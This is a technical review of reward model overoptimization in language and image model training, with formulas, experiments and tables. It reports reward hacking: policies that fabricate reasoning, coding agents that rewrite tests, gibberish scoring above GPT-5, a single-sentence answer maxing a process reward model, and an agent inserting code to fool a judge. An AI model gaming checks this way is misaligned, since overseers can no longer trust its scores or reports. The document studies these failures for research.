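They proved that if the rewards of the reference policy's outputs are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from the reference policy is arbitrarily close to zero. Such a policy copies the reference policy nearly all the time and occasionally produces an output with an enormous reward. Under the power law above, a reward beyond 1,000 has a probability of one in a billion. Raising that probability to one in a thousand adds at least about 1 to the average reward and only 0.013 nats to the KL divergence. Raising the probability of a reward beyond a million to one in a million adds a similar amount of reward and only 0.00003 nats.

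With a light-tailed distribution such as $P(X > t) = e^{-t}$, both changes require about 1 nat, because extreme rewards are much rarer. In terms of the threshold, a heavy tail means $\Delta$ grows faster than $M$, so $\Delta/M$ has no upper limit and no value of β is large enough to be safe. If the extreme rewards come from errors in the reward model and true quality is light-tailed, the policy's outputs are on average hardly better than the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

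The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but training might not find it. If the reward model's error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, however, and quality has no upper limit, then lowering β raises quality without limit. Independence is a strong assumption. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality but varies most among mediocre outputs. Selecting for high reward then yields mediocre outputs.

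To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. Starling's rewards for 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 2 were roughly normally distributed, and so were the Pythia model's rewards for random tokens. The distribution of Starling's rewards for 30,000 sequences of random tokens was ambiguous. They judged the evidence consistent with light tails.

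However, samples provide little information about the far tail. A set of 16,000 texts is unlikely to include anything much rarer than 1 in 16,000, which corresponds to an $M$ of about 10, whereas the policy that wrote about the refrigerator had moved 250 nats. Kwa and colleagues therefore also searched for high-reward sequences by swapping tokens. The best sequence they found scored only about 2 points above Llama 2's average output, and Llama 2 would generate it with a probability of about $e^{-1340}$.

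From those numbers, the threshold β for this sequence is between 0.0014 and 0.0019, so even a weak penalty would keep the best policy from using it. The calculation covers one sequence from one search. A family of similar sequences would have a higher total probability, and a stronger search might find higher rewards, including for gibberish. Based on the measurements, heavy tails don't explain overoptimization in practice. Kwa and colleagues suggest instead that error and quality are dependent, because the features that produce a large error also tend to make the output worse. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training against imperfect reward models has worked as well as it has.

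### Newer measurements

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later extended the curves to methods that train the policy directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgments to measure quality and found that the formula for reinforcement learning fitted these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline in quality. So a policy can overoptimize a fixed set of comparisons even without a frozen reward model to exploit.

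*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reuses the gold-model design with much newer models. The gold model has 70 billion parameters, and the proxies, based on Qwen3, have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. Aouad and colleagues asked how the highest gold score that optimization can reach depends on $m$, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Gao and colleagues had also varied $m$ but hadn't found a clean formula.

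Their theory treats the true rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $k$ such draws is on average about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log k}$ above the mean. Since $m$ comparisons involve at most $2m$ responses, of which a fraction $p$ suit a given prompt, no policy within a KL divergence of $K$ can gain more than

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pm)\}}$$

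Beyond a KL divergence of about $\log(pm)$, further optimization has no more information to use. When the number of comparisons is the limiting factor, progress is very slow, because squaring that number raises the limit by only about 41%. However, the assumption of independence ignores the fact that a real reward model generalizes from the responses in its training data to similar ones. Errors in that generalization make the gold score fall instead of levelling off.

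Aouad and colleagues increased the number of comparisons, $m$, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the peak gold score on 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, the predicted $\sqrt{\log m}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, $\log m$ explained 99.0%, and linear growth in $m$ explained 57.1%. These results clearly rule out linear growth for that proxy but hardly distinguish $\sqrt{\log m}$ from $\log m$. The difference between those two formulas was statistically significant for the two larger proxies when the labels contained no noise.

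These results come from best-of-n with up to 8,192 responses and from reweighting the same responses to imitate the best policy under a KL penalty. Aouad and colleagues trained no policy, and 8,192 responses correspond to a KL divergence of only 8 nats. The experiment updates the early part of the curve but doesn't reach the distances at which Stiennon and colleagues found the strange summaries. It also used no human raters, so the 2020 result from Stiennon and colleagues remains important.

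### Learned and checkable rewards in current training

Since those summaries, developers have found a way to train on some tasks without a learned reward model. A program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run code against a set of tests. Training on such signals is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025), most tasks lack the rule-based rewards available in mathematics and coding, and need a reward model learned from data.

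Learned rewards are still the usual choice for qualities that are hard to reduce to a rule, such as helpfulness, tone and safety. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Liu, Shi and Sun, describes the standard framework for aligning language models with human values as training a reward model, then optimizing the policy against it. In some pipelines another AI model replaces the human raters. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that the policy can then exploit that model's blind spots and biases.

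In the standard framework, the reward model is frozen while the policy trains, but developers may replace it between rounds. Stiennon and colleagues used several versions as they collected more comparisons. How long leading developers now use one reward model, and how hard they optimize against it, depends on each company's training recipe and can't be determined from a general survey of methods.

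Replacing the reward model with a program leaves the optimization unchanged. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the KL-penalized objective is the same for human preferences and verifiable rewards except for the source of the reward, so the best policy is still the reference policy reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. But if the program gives a reward of 1 for passing its check and 0 for failing, no output can get a reward of 20. There is also no trained network that could give wrong scores to outputs unlike its training data.

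A check can still accept outputs it shouldn't. Wang and colleagues describe policies that guess the correct answer and then fabricate the reasoning, and coding agents that rewrite the tests. The formula for the best policy shows why a KL penalty doesn't prevent this. All passing outputs receive the same reward, so their probabilities rise by the same factor and keep the proportions they had under the reference policy. If the reference policy solves a hard programming problem honestly once in a million attempts and tampers with the tests once in ten thousand, tampering outnumbers honest solutions by 100 to 1 among the best policy's passing outputs, whatever the value of β.

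## Nonsense text that language reward models score highly

The most heavily optimized summaries that Stiennon and colleagues produced were badly distorted but still gave the gist of each post. A closer match to an image of static that a classifier labels "lion" would be a meaningless answer that a reward model scores above a good one. Kwa and colleagues searched for high-scoring text by swapping tokens and gained only about 2 points. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger search and found gibberish that scored far higher than good answers.

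### Gibberish found by reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues' main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. A language model trained against it would normally write fluent text, so they put a fixed substitution between the policy and the reward model that swapped each token the policy wrote for another. In one setting, the substitution was a random shuffle of the vocabulary. In the other, they used a Qwen model as the policy and decoded its token numbers with the reward model's Llama vocabulary, in which the same numbers stand for different words. Either way, fluent text turned into gibberish before the reward model scored it. They also set the KL penalty to zero.

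They trained on 10,000 prompts from real users and tested on 100 others, with eight answers to each. For comparison, they scored GPT-5's answers and strings of 2,048 random tokens. They then repeated the experiment on a Qwen reward model from the same series. The table gives the average scores and the share of answers that scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

| Text | Llama reward model | Beat GPT-5 | Qwen reward model | Beat GPT-5 |
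|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | +17.48 | | +8.12 | |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Optimized, mismatched vocabularies | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Optimized, shuffled vocabulary | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The policy's answer consisted of programming terms such as "BrowserAnimationModule", scraps of several languages and stray punctuation. The Llama reward model scored this answer 43.75 and GPT-5's story 30.63.

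Random nonsense scored badly, so these reward models don't score gibberish highly in general. They do better here than many image classifiers, perhaps because a reward model can return a low number. Shuffling the vocabulary didn't fool the Llama model by itself either, and the failures appeared only once the search began. Before training, the shuffled text averaged −18.15, and only about 1% of the answers beat GPT-5's.

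The training algorithm helps explain how the policy climbed from such a low start. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to each prompt and weights answer $i$, with reward $R_i$, by

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover the answers to that prompt. Answers with positive weights become more probable. Only an answer's standing within its group counts, so if seven answers score −18 and one scores −17, training strongly reinforces the last one, though all eight are terrible.

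The high scores also depended on having the whole answer. In the setting with mismatched vocabularies, Zhang and colleagues cut the answers off at 256-token intervals and scored each truncated answer with the Llama model. The shortest ones scored below zero, and the first 1,792 tokens averaged only about +7. Adding the final 256 tokens raised the average above +30. Zhang and colleagues attribute the jump to length, but truncating an answer also removes its ending, so the test doesn't separate the two effects. The policy was scored only on whole answers during training, so it wasn't rewarded for openings that scored well by themselves.

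Very short answers leave much less room for such failures. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" For the two models it discusses in detail, the highest-scoring tokens were sensible words, led by "LOVE" and "freedom". One of the two ranked fragments of computer code among the worst answers, yet the gibberish that beat GPT-5 was full of such fragments. Different reward models scored that gibberish, but the comparison suggests that its high score comes from a long combination of tokens rather than from the individual tokens.

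### The distance from fluent text

Zhang and colleagues showed that reinforcement learning can find nonsense text that reward models score highly. They didn't show that ordinary training would find it, because they had removed the KL penalty and remapped the policy's tokens. The remapping may matter more than it seems, because it made the policy start with gibberish, where it could raise its reward only by finding higher-scoring gibberish. A policy that writes fluent answers already scores fairly well, and most gibberish scores far worse, so small steps towards gibberish would usually lower its reward and be reversed by training. Such a policy might still reach high-scoring gibberish through a series of small changes that each raise the score, but Zhang and colleagues didn't look for one.

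The threshold $\beta = \Delta/M$ roughly indicates how much a KL penalty would help. The shuffled gibberish outscored GPT-5's answers by 26.3 points. If a reference policy would write such text with probability $e^{-10{,}000}$, or about 5 nats per token, and its ordinary answers scored as well as GPT-5's, optimization would favor gibberish only at a β below 0.0026. That figure doesn't carry over to other reward models because their scales differ. The average scores that Christian and colleagues recorded for the same one-word answers ranged from −30.4 to +16.6 across models.

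### Reward models that score reasoning steps

A policy can earn high scores for worthless text even without remapping. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two process reward models, which score each step of a worked solution rather than the answer as a whole. It used them to train a small language model (1.5 billion parameters) on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. The frozen process reward model supplied the only reward, so the policy received no feedback on whether its final answers were right.

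The first scorer, a Skywork model with 1.5 billion parameters, estimates after each step how likely the solution is to succeed, and the reward was its estimate after the last step. During training the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never passed 4%. The second, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, looks for the first wrong step. The reward for a solution with steps scored $r_1, \dots, r_n$ was therefore the lowest of the scores:

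$$R = \min_i r_i$$

This reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with the single sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence makes no mathematical claim, so it contains no wrong step to penalize.

The policy was probably too weak for the task. A model of that size can solve very few AIME problems, so training had few correct solutions to reinforce, and accuracy was already too low to fall much. On easier problems, the same scorers might have improved the policy for a while before it began to exploit them.

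Tiwari and colleagues also asked what the first scorer had been rewarding. They took solutions to problems from the following year's competition, had another model rephrase them without changing the mathematics, and scored them again. The untrained policy's solutions averaged 0.246 and the trained policy's 0.641, which fell to 0.472 after rephrasing. The share of the gain that disappeared was

$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} = 43\%$$

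They attribute this share to style. The other 57% survived rephrasing, but accuracy was too low for better mathematics to explain most of it. It may come from solutions that look more elaborate however they are worded. The experiment did not rephrase solutions from the untrained policy, so rephrasing itself could have caused some of the drop. That effect is probably small, since rephrasing ordinary solutions lowered the scores from a larger Skywork model by only 0.02 on average.

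Tiwari and colleagues conclude from these results that process reward models detect fluency and don't verify reasoning, which is too strong for the Qwen model. When they inserted a false assumption into an ordinary solution, its score fell by 0.78 on average, compared with 0.15 for the larger Skywork model. The Qwen model can evidently detect many errors in a real solution, but the policy's outputs contained nothing for it to check.

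Tiwari and colleagues used gradients to search for 100-token strings that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. Against the small Skywork model, a string made largely of connectives and formatting marks raised the average score from 0.237 to 0.954, and it worked almost as well on new problems. The search failed against the Qwen model, which made that model seem harder to fool. They attributed the failure to the minimum rule, which scores a solution by its worst step, so raising one step's score doesn't help if another step is worse. A policy trained with reinforcement learning got around this by writing only one step.

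### Ensembles of reward models

One possible defence is to require a high score from each of several reward models. This works if their errors differ, because an output that exploits one model will then score poorly with the rest. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this by training 25 reward models for each task and model size. They pretrained five language models, changing only the random seed, then turned each into five reward models, changing only the seed for the last stage of training. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons, but their scores differed on outputs that one of them had selected, especially between models with different pretraining seeds.

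Combining the scores takes some care, because each model's zero point is arbitrary and may differ from prompt to prompt. Taking the lowest or middle score would then mean nothing. For each comparison between a preferred output $y_w$ and a rejected output $y_l$, Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty to the training loss:

$$\eta\,\big(r(x,y_w) + r(x,y_l)\big)^2$$

It pulls the two rewards towards equal distances on either side of zero. Five models were then combined in several ways, including the mean, the median and, more cautiously, the mean minus the standard deviation.

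Ensembles of reward models helped, and pretraining their members separately helped more. In one test, reward models selected the best of several candidate summaries, and a larger reward model scored each selection against the starting policy's summary. The selection scored higher 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared pretraining, and 90% with a separately pretrained ensemble. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point, and the larger model's scores then often fell while the training reward rose. This happened most often with single reward models and least often with separately pretrained ensembles. Evaluation by a judge that hadn't been trained on the same human comparisons showed more overoptimization than evaluation by the larger reward model, so an evaluator that shares the reward model's training data can make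 the results look too good.

Some exploits worked on every reward model in the ensemble. Policies trained to be helpful began to answer in lists. About 8% of the answers in the human comparisons were lists, but after training against the ensemble, roughly half of the policies' answers were. Policies trained to summarize Reddit posts doubled the length of their summaries and copied more from the post. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, since a vague summary has fewer facts to get wrong.

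An ensemble can't stop this because the cautious rule, which subtracts the standard deviation from the mean, penalizes only disagreement. If four models give an output a 2 and the fifth gives it −8, the mean is 0, the standard deviation is 4 and the combined score is −4. If all five give it a 2, nothing is subtracted, even if they are all wrong. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, ensemble members tend to disagree near the boundary between preferred and rejected outputs, but far from the training data they can all extrapolate in the same mistaken way. Images evolved against three classifiers at once likewise exploited what the networks shared.

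Pretraining five models is expensive, and researchers have since mostly looked for cheaper ensembles. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that put several output layers on one shared network, train small add-on modules for a single model, or average the weights of models trained under different conditions. Their members share most of a network or its pretraining, which saves money, but experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that shared pretraining also makes the members' errors more alike.

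An ensemble of reward models might do better against gibberish than against lists. The human comparisons slightly favoured longer summaries, so every reward model trained on them could learn and exaggerate that preference. The score of 43.75 for a string of code fragments may be due more to the peculiarities of one network. But Zhang and colleagues don't report testing whether gibberish found against one reward model fools another, so this is a guess.

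### Readable and unreadable exploits in ordinary training

A readable exploit is text in ordinary language that gets a high score it doesn't deserve, such as a padded summary or a promise to solve the problem step by step. An unreadable exploit is high-scoring nonsense. Readable exploits often appear when a policy is optimized directly against its scorer. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on faulty graders, describes a case in which 94.26% of a policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", because the language model judging them tended to accept any answer that opened like reasoning.

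The formula for the best policy explains why readable exploits should appear before gibberish. If a policy starts with lists in 8% of its answers, the odds of a list must rise by a factor of 11.5 for lists to make up half, which takes a reward advantage of only 2.4β. For gibberish with a starting probability of $e^{-10{,}000}$ to make up half, the advantage has to be about 10,000β. A KL penalty can therefore keep a policy from producing gibberish while hardly affecting its use of lists.

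Unreadable exploits do sometimes occur in ordinary training. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems without remapping its tokens. A program compared each answer with the known solution. If it found no match, a small language model, the verifier, wrote out its reasoning and decided whether the two were equivalent. After about 450 rounds the training reward jumped, while GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy fell steeply. The policy was answering with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with long strings of random characters. In one case the right answer was 0.3, and the verifier accepted a brace because it interpreted it as the set {0.3}.

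Several conditions made this easier than exploiting a reward model under a KL penalty. Huang and colleagues set the penalty to zero, so the policy was not penalized for improbable text. A single brace is also not very improbable, so a policy can produce it by chance, unlike a particular string of 2,048 tokens. The verifier also wrote out its reasoning, which the policy could mislead. Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned this verifier to judge ordinary answers more accurately, but fine-tuning also made it accept more of the wrong answers that opened with a claim to be correct (35.0%, up from 21.7%).

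The verifier that Huang and colleagues started from accepted 23.6% of answers that were just a single symbol, yet the policy trained against it never exploited this weakness. They suspect the policy wasn't strong enough to do so. Chance may also play a part. In another experiment covered by *Checking the Checkers*, training against a judge that only accepts or rejects answers collapsed in five of ten runs with different random seeds, mostly to empty outputs.

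A verifier that gives its verdict without writing any reasoning did much better. Its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment for all 550 rounds, and it accepted hardly any of the trick answers that Huang and colleagues wrote by hand. They recommend this kind of verifier for training. But the reward models that scored gibberish above GPT-5's answers also return a number without writing any reasoning, so leaving out the reasoning doesn't protect a scorer against every search.

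Unreadable exploits are easier for developers to notice and block than readable ones. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a benchmark for AI agents, reports that an agent trained against a language-model judge began to insert increasingly complicated code into its actions, which led the judge to accept them by mistake. Adding a general style check stopped this. Such a check can reject code where a message should be, but it has no obvious way to distinguish a useful list from one written because the reward model scores lists highly.

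## Image generators trained against frozen image scorers

Image generators allow a closer comparison with fooling images than language models do. The policy makes pictures, and the scorer is a frozen image network, often built on CLIP, that a search over pixels can fool. People can see whether the results are static, distorted objects or good pictures. The main remaining difference is that the generator already draws recognizable pictures before training starts. The early experiments used no KL penalty, so such a penalty can't explain any pictures that stayed recognizable.

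### Two ways to train a diffusion model on a reward

Most of these experiments use diffusion models, which are networks trained to remove noise that developers have added to photographs. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise $x_T$ and removes a little at a time, guided by a written prompt $c$, until it reaches a finished image $x_0$. Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open model from 2022, took 50 steps in the experiments below.

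Training by trial and error needs the probability of each output, which nobody can calculate exactly for a whole diffusion image. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by treating each denoising step as a separate action. A step draws the next, slightly cleaner image from a normal distribution whose mean the network computes, so its probability is easy to calculate. Their method, denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), follows the gradient

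$$\nabla_\phi\, \mathbb{E}[r(x_0,c)] = \mathbb{E}\Big[r(x_0,c) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\phi \log p_\phi(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\Big]$$

where $\phi$ stands for the generator's weights. A high reward for the finished image makes every step that led to it more probable. DDPO uses only the score, so the scorer can be any program that returns a number.

Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, used the scorer's gradients as well. Their method, DRaFT, backpropagates from the score through the picture into the generator's weights. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the picture with respect to those weights, then

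$$\nabla_\phi\, r(x_0,c) = J^{\top}\, \nabla_{x} r(x_0,c)$$

The factor $\nabla_x r$ is the gradient that a pixel search follows. But a small step in the weights changes the picture by about $\eta\, J J^{\top} \nabla_x r$, so a fine pattern that would raise the score appears only to the extent that a small change in the weights can produce it. The matrix $AA^{\top}$ filters the gradient in a similar way when a search uses Fourier coordinates. Unlike $A$, $J$ changes during training, so patterns that are hard to produce at first may become easier.

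DRaFT worked better when it backpropagated through only the last denoising step than through all 50, apparently because the gradients grew uncontrollably over long chains. It also keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added weights, called LoRA weights.

### Aesthetic scores and loss of variety

Both groups trained against the LAION aesthetics predictor, a small model on top of CLIP that estimates how people would rate a picture from 1 to 10. The prompts were the names of 45 common animals. DDPO shifted the generator's output from natural-looking pictures to artistic drawings. This is unsurprising, since most of the highest-rated pictures in the predictor's training data were artworks.

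DRaFT's pictures also improved at first, but then the generator began producing nearly the same high-scoring picture each time. Clark and colleagues tried to prevent this by randomly switching off up to 95% of the predictor's units, but it didn't help. Rewarding differences between pictures brought back some variety but lowered the aesthetic score and made the pictures overly stylized. The heavily optimized Reddit summaries similarly repeated stock phrases.

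Clark and colleagues then trained Stable Diffusion against HPSv2, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on people's choices between pairs of generated images. Training raised its average HPSv2 score from 0.2695 to 0.3536, while the best untrained generator in the comparison reached only 0.2786. When they trained against PickScore instead, another scorer derived from CLIP and human choices, the HPSv2 average rose only to 0.2870, about a fifth of the gain. The other four fifths isn't necessarily all error, because the two scorers may favour different real qualities. But the difference shows how much of an improvement can depend on the choice of scorer, even when both scorers learned from human preferences.

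Training also had benefits. A generator trained on a mix of three scorers almost always drew "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly, while the original generator did so less than half the time. But the trained generator sometimes added elaborate detail when the prompt asked for a simple drawing.

### Noise and misleading writing

DDPO produced noise with one reward, the picture's file size after JPEG compression. As training continued, the animals in the pictures disappeared, leaving only fine-grained noise. Clark and colleagues rewarded the error that JPEG compression leaves in a picture and saw a similar loss of content; one picture showed an octopus with more than eight arms.

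These pictures look more like fooling images than any others in the two projects, but the scorer scored them correctly, because noise is hard to compress. The problem was the choice of reward. The result also shows that the generator can learn to produce noise if each step towards noise raises the reward. Making a picture of an animal slightly noisier probably lowers its aesthetic score, so training against the aesthetic predictor would move away from noise early on, even if some static would score very highly. The same obstacle may keep a fluent language model from reaching high-scoring gibberish.

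Black and colleagues also used a scorer that included LLaVA, a vision-language model. LLaVA described each picture, and the reward measured how closely the description matched the prompt. With prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike", the pictures came to match the text much better, though nearly all also became more cartoon-like. The original generator had never managed to draw a dolphin riding a bike, so training had no success on that prompt to reinforce. It improved on that prompt because training on other prompts changed the same weights, so sharing weights can spread useful skills as well as tricks.

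When prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator wrote the number into the picture instead of drawing that many. One image shows eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas", and LLaVA treated the words as evidence of six turtles. People can easily recognize the turtles and see that the count is wrong. CLIP can also be misled by lettering, an effect Fort and Whitaker had to suppress in their pixel search.

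Black and colleagues took their sample pictures from the last version of each generator before it began to deteriorate, which they picked by hand. The samples therefore show what a person can get by stopping the training in time, but not what the generators produce if it continues.

### KL penalties on newer generators

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, tested what a KL penalty changes. They used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a flow matching model, which is a close relative of a diffusion model but normally follows a fixed path from the starting noise to the picture. They added randomness to each step and trained the model with GRPO, the algorithm from the gibberish experiments. When each step has a normal distribution with a fixed spread $\sigma_t$, the KL divergence at that step is simple:

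$$\text{KL}_t = \frac{\|\mu_\phi - \mu_{\text{ref}}\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}$$

Here $\mu_\phi$ and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ are the means that the trained model and the frozen reference model compute from the same noisy image. The penalty grows with the square of the difference between them, so it discourages large changes much more than small ones.

The experiments used three rewards. For composition, an object detector checked whether the picture had the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. For lettering, the reward measured how closely the text in the picture matched the requested words. The third reward was PickScore. Liu and colleagues then checked picture quality on separate prompts with scorers that the training hadn't used, including DeQA, a quality rater built on a language model, and ImageReward, which predicts human preferences. Before training, the model scored 4.07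 on DeQA and 0.87 on ImageReward.

| Training reward | KL penalty | Task score (before training) | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | No | 0.95 (0.63) | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| Composition | Yes | 0.95 (0.63) | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Lettering | No | 0.93 (0.59) | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Lettering | Yes | 0.92 (0.59) | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 (21.72) | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 (21.72) | 4.22 | 1.28 |

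The versions trained with and without a KL penalty both reached 0.95 on composition, but only the one with the penalty kept its picture quality. Liu and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty isn't equivalent to stopping early, although it makes training take longer. Gao and colleagues had found the opposite for language models, where a penalty only reduced how far the policy moved.

The kind of reward may explain the difference. An object detector that checks for four giraffes gives a sharp picture and an ugly one the same full score. Under the formula for the best policy with the penalty, these pictures keep the same relative proportions as in the reference policy, so most of them stay sharp. Without the penalty, nothing in the reward preserves sharpness. When a reward model is meant to score the whole output, fewer qualities depend on the penalty to preserve them. The PickScore results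 fit this explanation, since quality hardly changed without the penalty. But variety collapsed, and different starting noise led to nearly identical pictures.

Other work has had less success with a KL penalty. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025), which proposes training the scorer along with the generator, reports that adding the penalty lowered both the reward and the visual quality. It says the penalty's strength is hard to set because a large penalty blocks improvement and a small one doesn't stop the generator from exploiting the scorer. Clark and colleagues trained a generator against HPSv2 and used PickScore as a check. They got better results from shrinking the added LoRA weights after training than from a KL penalty or early stopping.

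He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, object that a uniform penalty also holds back pictures whose high scores are deserved. Training on lettering without their method gave them noisy storefronts with blurry backgrounds. They apply the penalty only to the pictures with the most suspicious scores, about a tenth of each batch. To find these, they compare the share of the batch that a picture beats on the training reward, $w(\tilde R)$, with the average share it beats on two other scorers:

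$$U = w(\tilde R) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(w(\hat R_1) + w(\hat R_2)\big)$$

A picture that beats 95% of the batch on lettering but only 20% and 30% on the other two scorers, the aesthetics predictor and ImageReward, gets a $U$ of 0.70. He and colleagues report that penalizing the tenth of pictures with the highest $U$ is enough to prevent the exploits. But as with ensembles of language reward models, the comparison can only expose errors that the other scorers don't share.

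### Distorted objects that the scorers miss

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, looked for errors that many scorers share. Their generator, Janus-Pro, builds a picture piece by piece, much as a language model generates text, rather than by diffusion. They trained it for about 3,000 steps with each of three rewards: a version of HPS, an object detector, and a language model that checks whether the picture matches the prompt.

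Training on HPS led to glaring, oversaturated colours, and the generator's scores on other quality measures began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps. The other two rewards led to simpler scenes centred on the requested objects. Generators trained on any of the three rewards produced bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs or bodies that merged into each other, such as a person with a bear's head. Combining HPS with the object detector made training steadier but didn't remove these distortions.

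Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures to test whether scorers detect such faults. The pictures in each pair were for the same prompt, and people had judged one sound and the other distorted. HPS scored the sound picture higher in 108 pairs, barely more than expected by chance. The aesthetics predictor did so in only 84. The object detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs, as expected, since it checks only whether the objects are present.

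This test also weakens the evidence for the KL penalty. DeQA, the measure with the largest difference in the table above, gave the higher score to the sound picture in only 104 of the 202 pairs. ImageReward did better, with 133 correct choices and 7 ties. The high DeQA scores may well reflect sharp, clean pictures, but they are weak evidence of whether, for example, a giraffe has the right number of legs.

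It's less clear that training caused the distortions. On WISE, a separate benchmark, the original Janus-Pro scored 0.355 for realism, and training on the three rewards raised this to between 0.41 and 0.475. The generator probably drew many distorted objects from the start, and the rewards penalized them only weakly. Combining HPS with a scorer designed to detect distortions raised realism from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered the aesthetic rating from 0.61 to 0.55, so at least part of what HPS rewards conflicts with realism.

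### Trained generators compared with pixel search

CLIP allows the most direct comparison between pixel search and generator training. Pixel searches against it produced noise or other unrecognizable images. When Clark and colleagues trained a generator on CLIP similarity, the score also rose and picture quality eventually fell, but they describe degraded pictures rather than noise. The aesthetics predictor, HPSv2 and PickScore all build on CLIP, so they may well share its weakness to pixel search.

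Gupta and colleagues fooled a ResNet-50 with nearly empty canvases. Clark and colleagues instead gave Stable Diffusion prompts such as "mouse" and rewarded it when a ResNet-50 labelled the picture a cat. The generator kept the shape of the mouse and covered it with cat-like textures. Like the red stitching in the evolved "baseball", these textures typical of the target category raised the score without the rest of the object. The reward was the logarithm of the classifier's confidence, so the pressure to change the picture fades once the classifier is confident.

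Searching inside a frozen generator gives results somewhere between these. *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) optimized the generator's starting noise to raise the aesthetic score. Without a regularizer, the pictures developed cartoon-like artifacts. A regularizer that kept the starting noise statistically similar to ordinary random noise reduced the artifacts and raised the scores from other networks.

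These comparisons combine separate experiments with different networks and amounts of search, so they can't show exactly how much protection a generator provides. Still, trained generators mostly produce recognizable pictures with something wrong, such as a repeated composition, a distorted body, the wrong texture or the wrong number of turtles. They produced pure noise when the reward favoured it at every step. DDPO and DRaFT had no KL penalty in their main experiments, so the generator's starting point and the path training took from it probably explain much of why the pictures stayed recognizable.

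### Whether access to the scorer's gradients matters

Gradients make the search much faster. DRaFT raised the aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO, which needed 50,000 scored pictures to reach 7.4. That comparison uses corrected DDPO results, because the original aesthetic reward had a bug. A developer who uses gradients can therefore overoptimize after far fewer pictures.

Gradients might also lead to worse exploits, since they show exactly which small changes raise the score. Hong and colleagues cite an earlier project that proposed this as a reason to train from scores alone. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) is consistent with this, because it reduced exploits by taking gradients from a scorer modified to be more robust. But a more robust scorer might also help a method that uses only scores, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the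 gradients.

Training from scores alone clearly doesn't prevent these failures. The model trained with DDPO learned to produce the misleading writing without gradients from LLaVA, and the one trained with Flow-GRPO on PickScore lost its variety when there was no penalty. In another DDPO experiment, Black and colleagues trained on ImageReward and checked the pictures with the aesthetics predictor. For the prompt "four wolves in the park", the aesthetics score began to drop within 25,000 scored pictures, although they didn't consider the decline severe.

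A fair test would train the same generator both ways, stop at the same score and ask people to compare the pictures. Clark and colleagues compared how quickly the methods raised the score, which doesn't show how the pictures compare at equal scores. *PAST* (2026) describes the problem as unresolved for diffusion models trained by reinforcement learning, and lists structural distortions, lost detail and uniform patterns among its effects.

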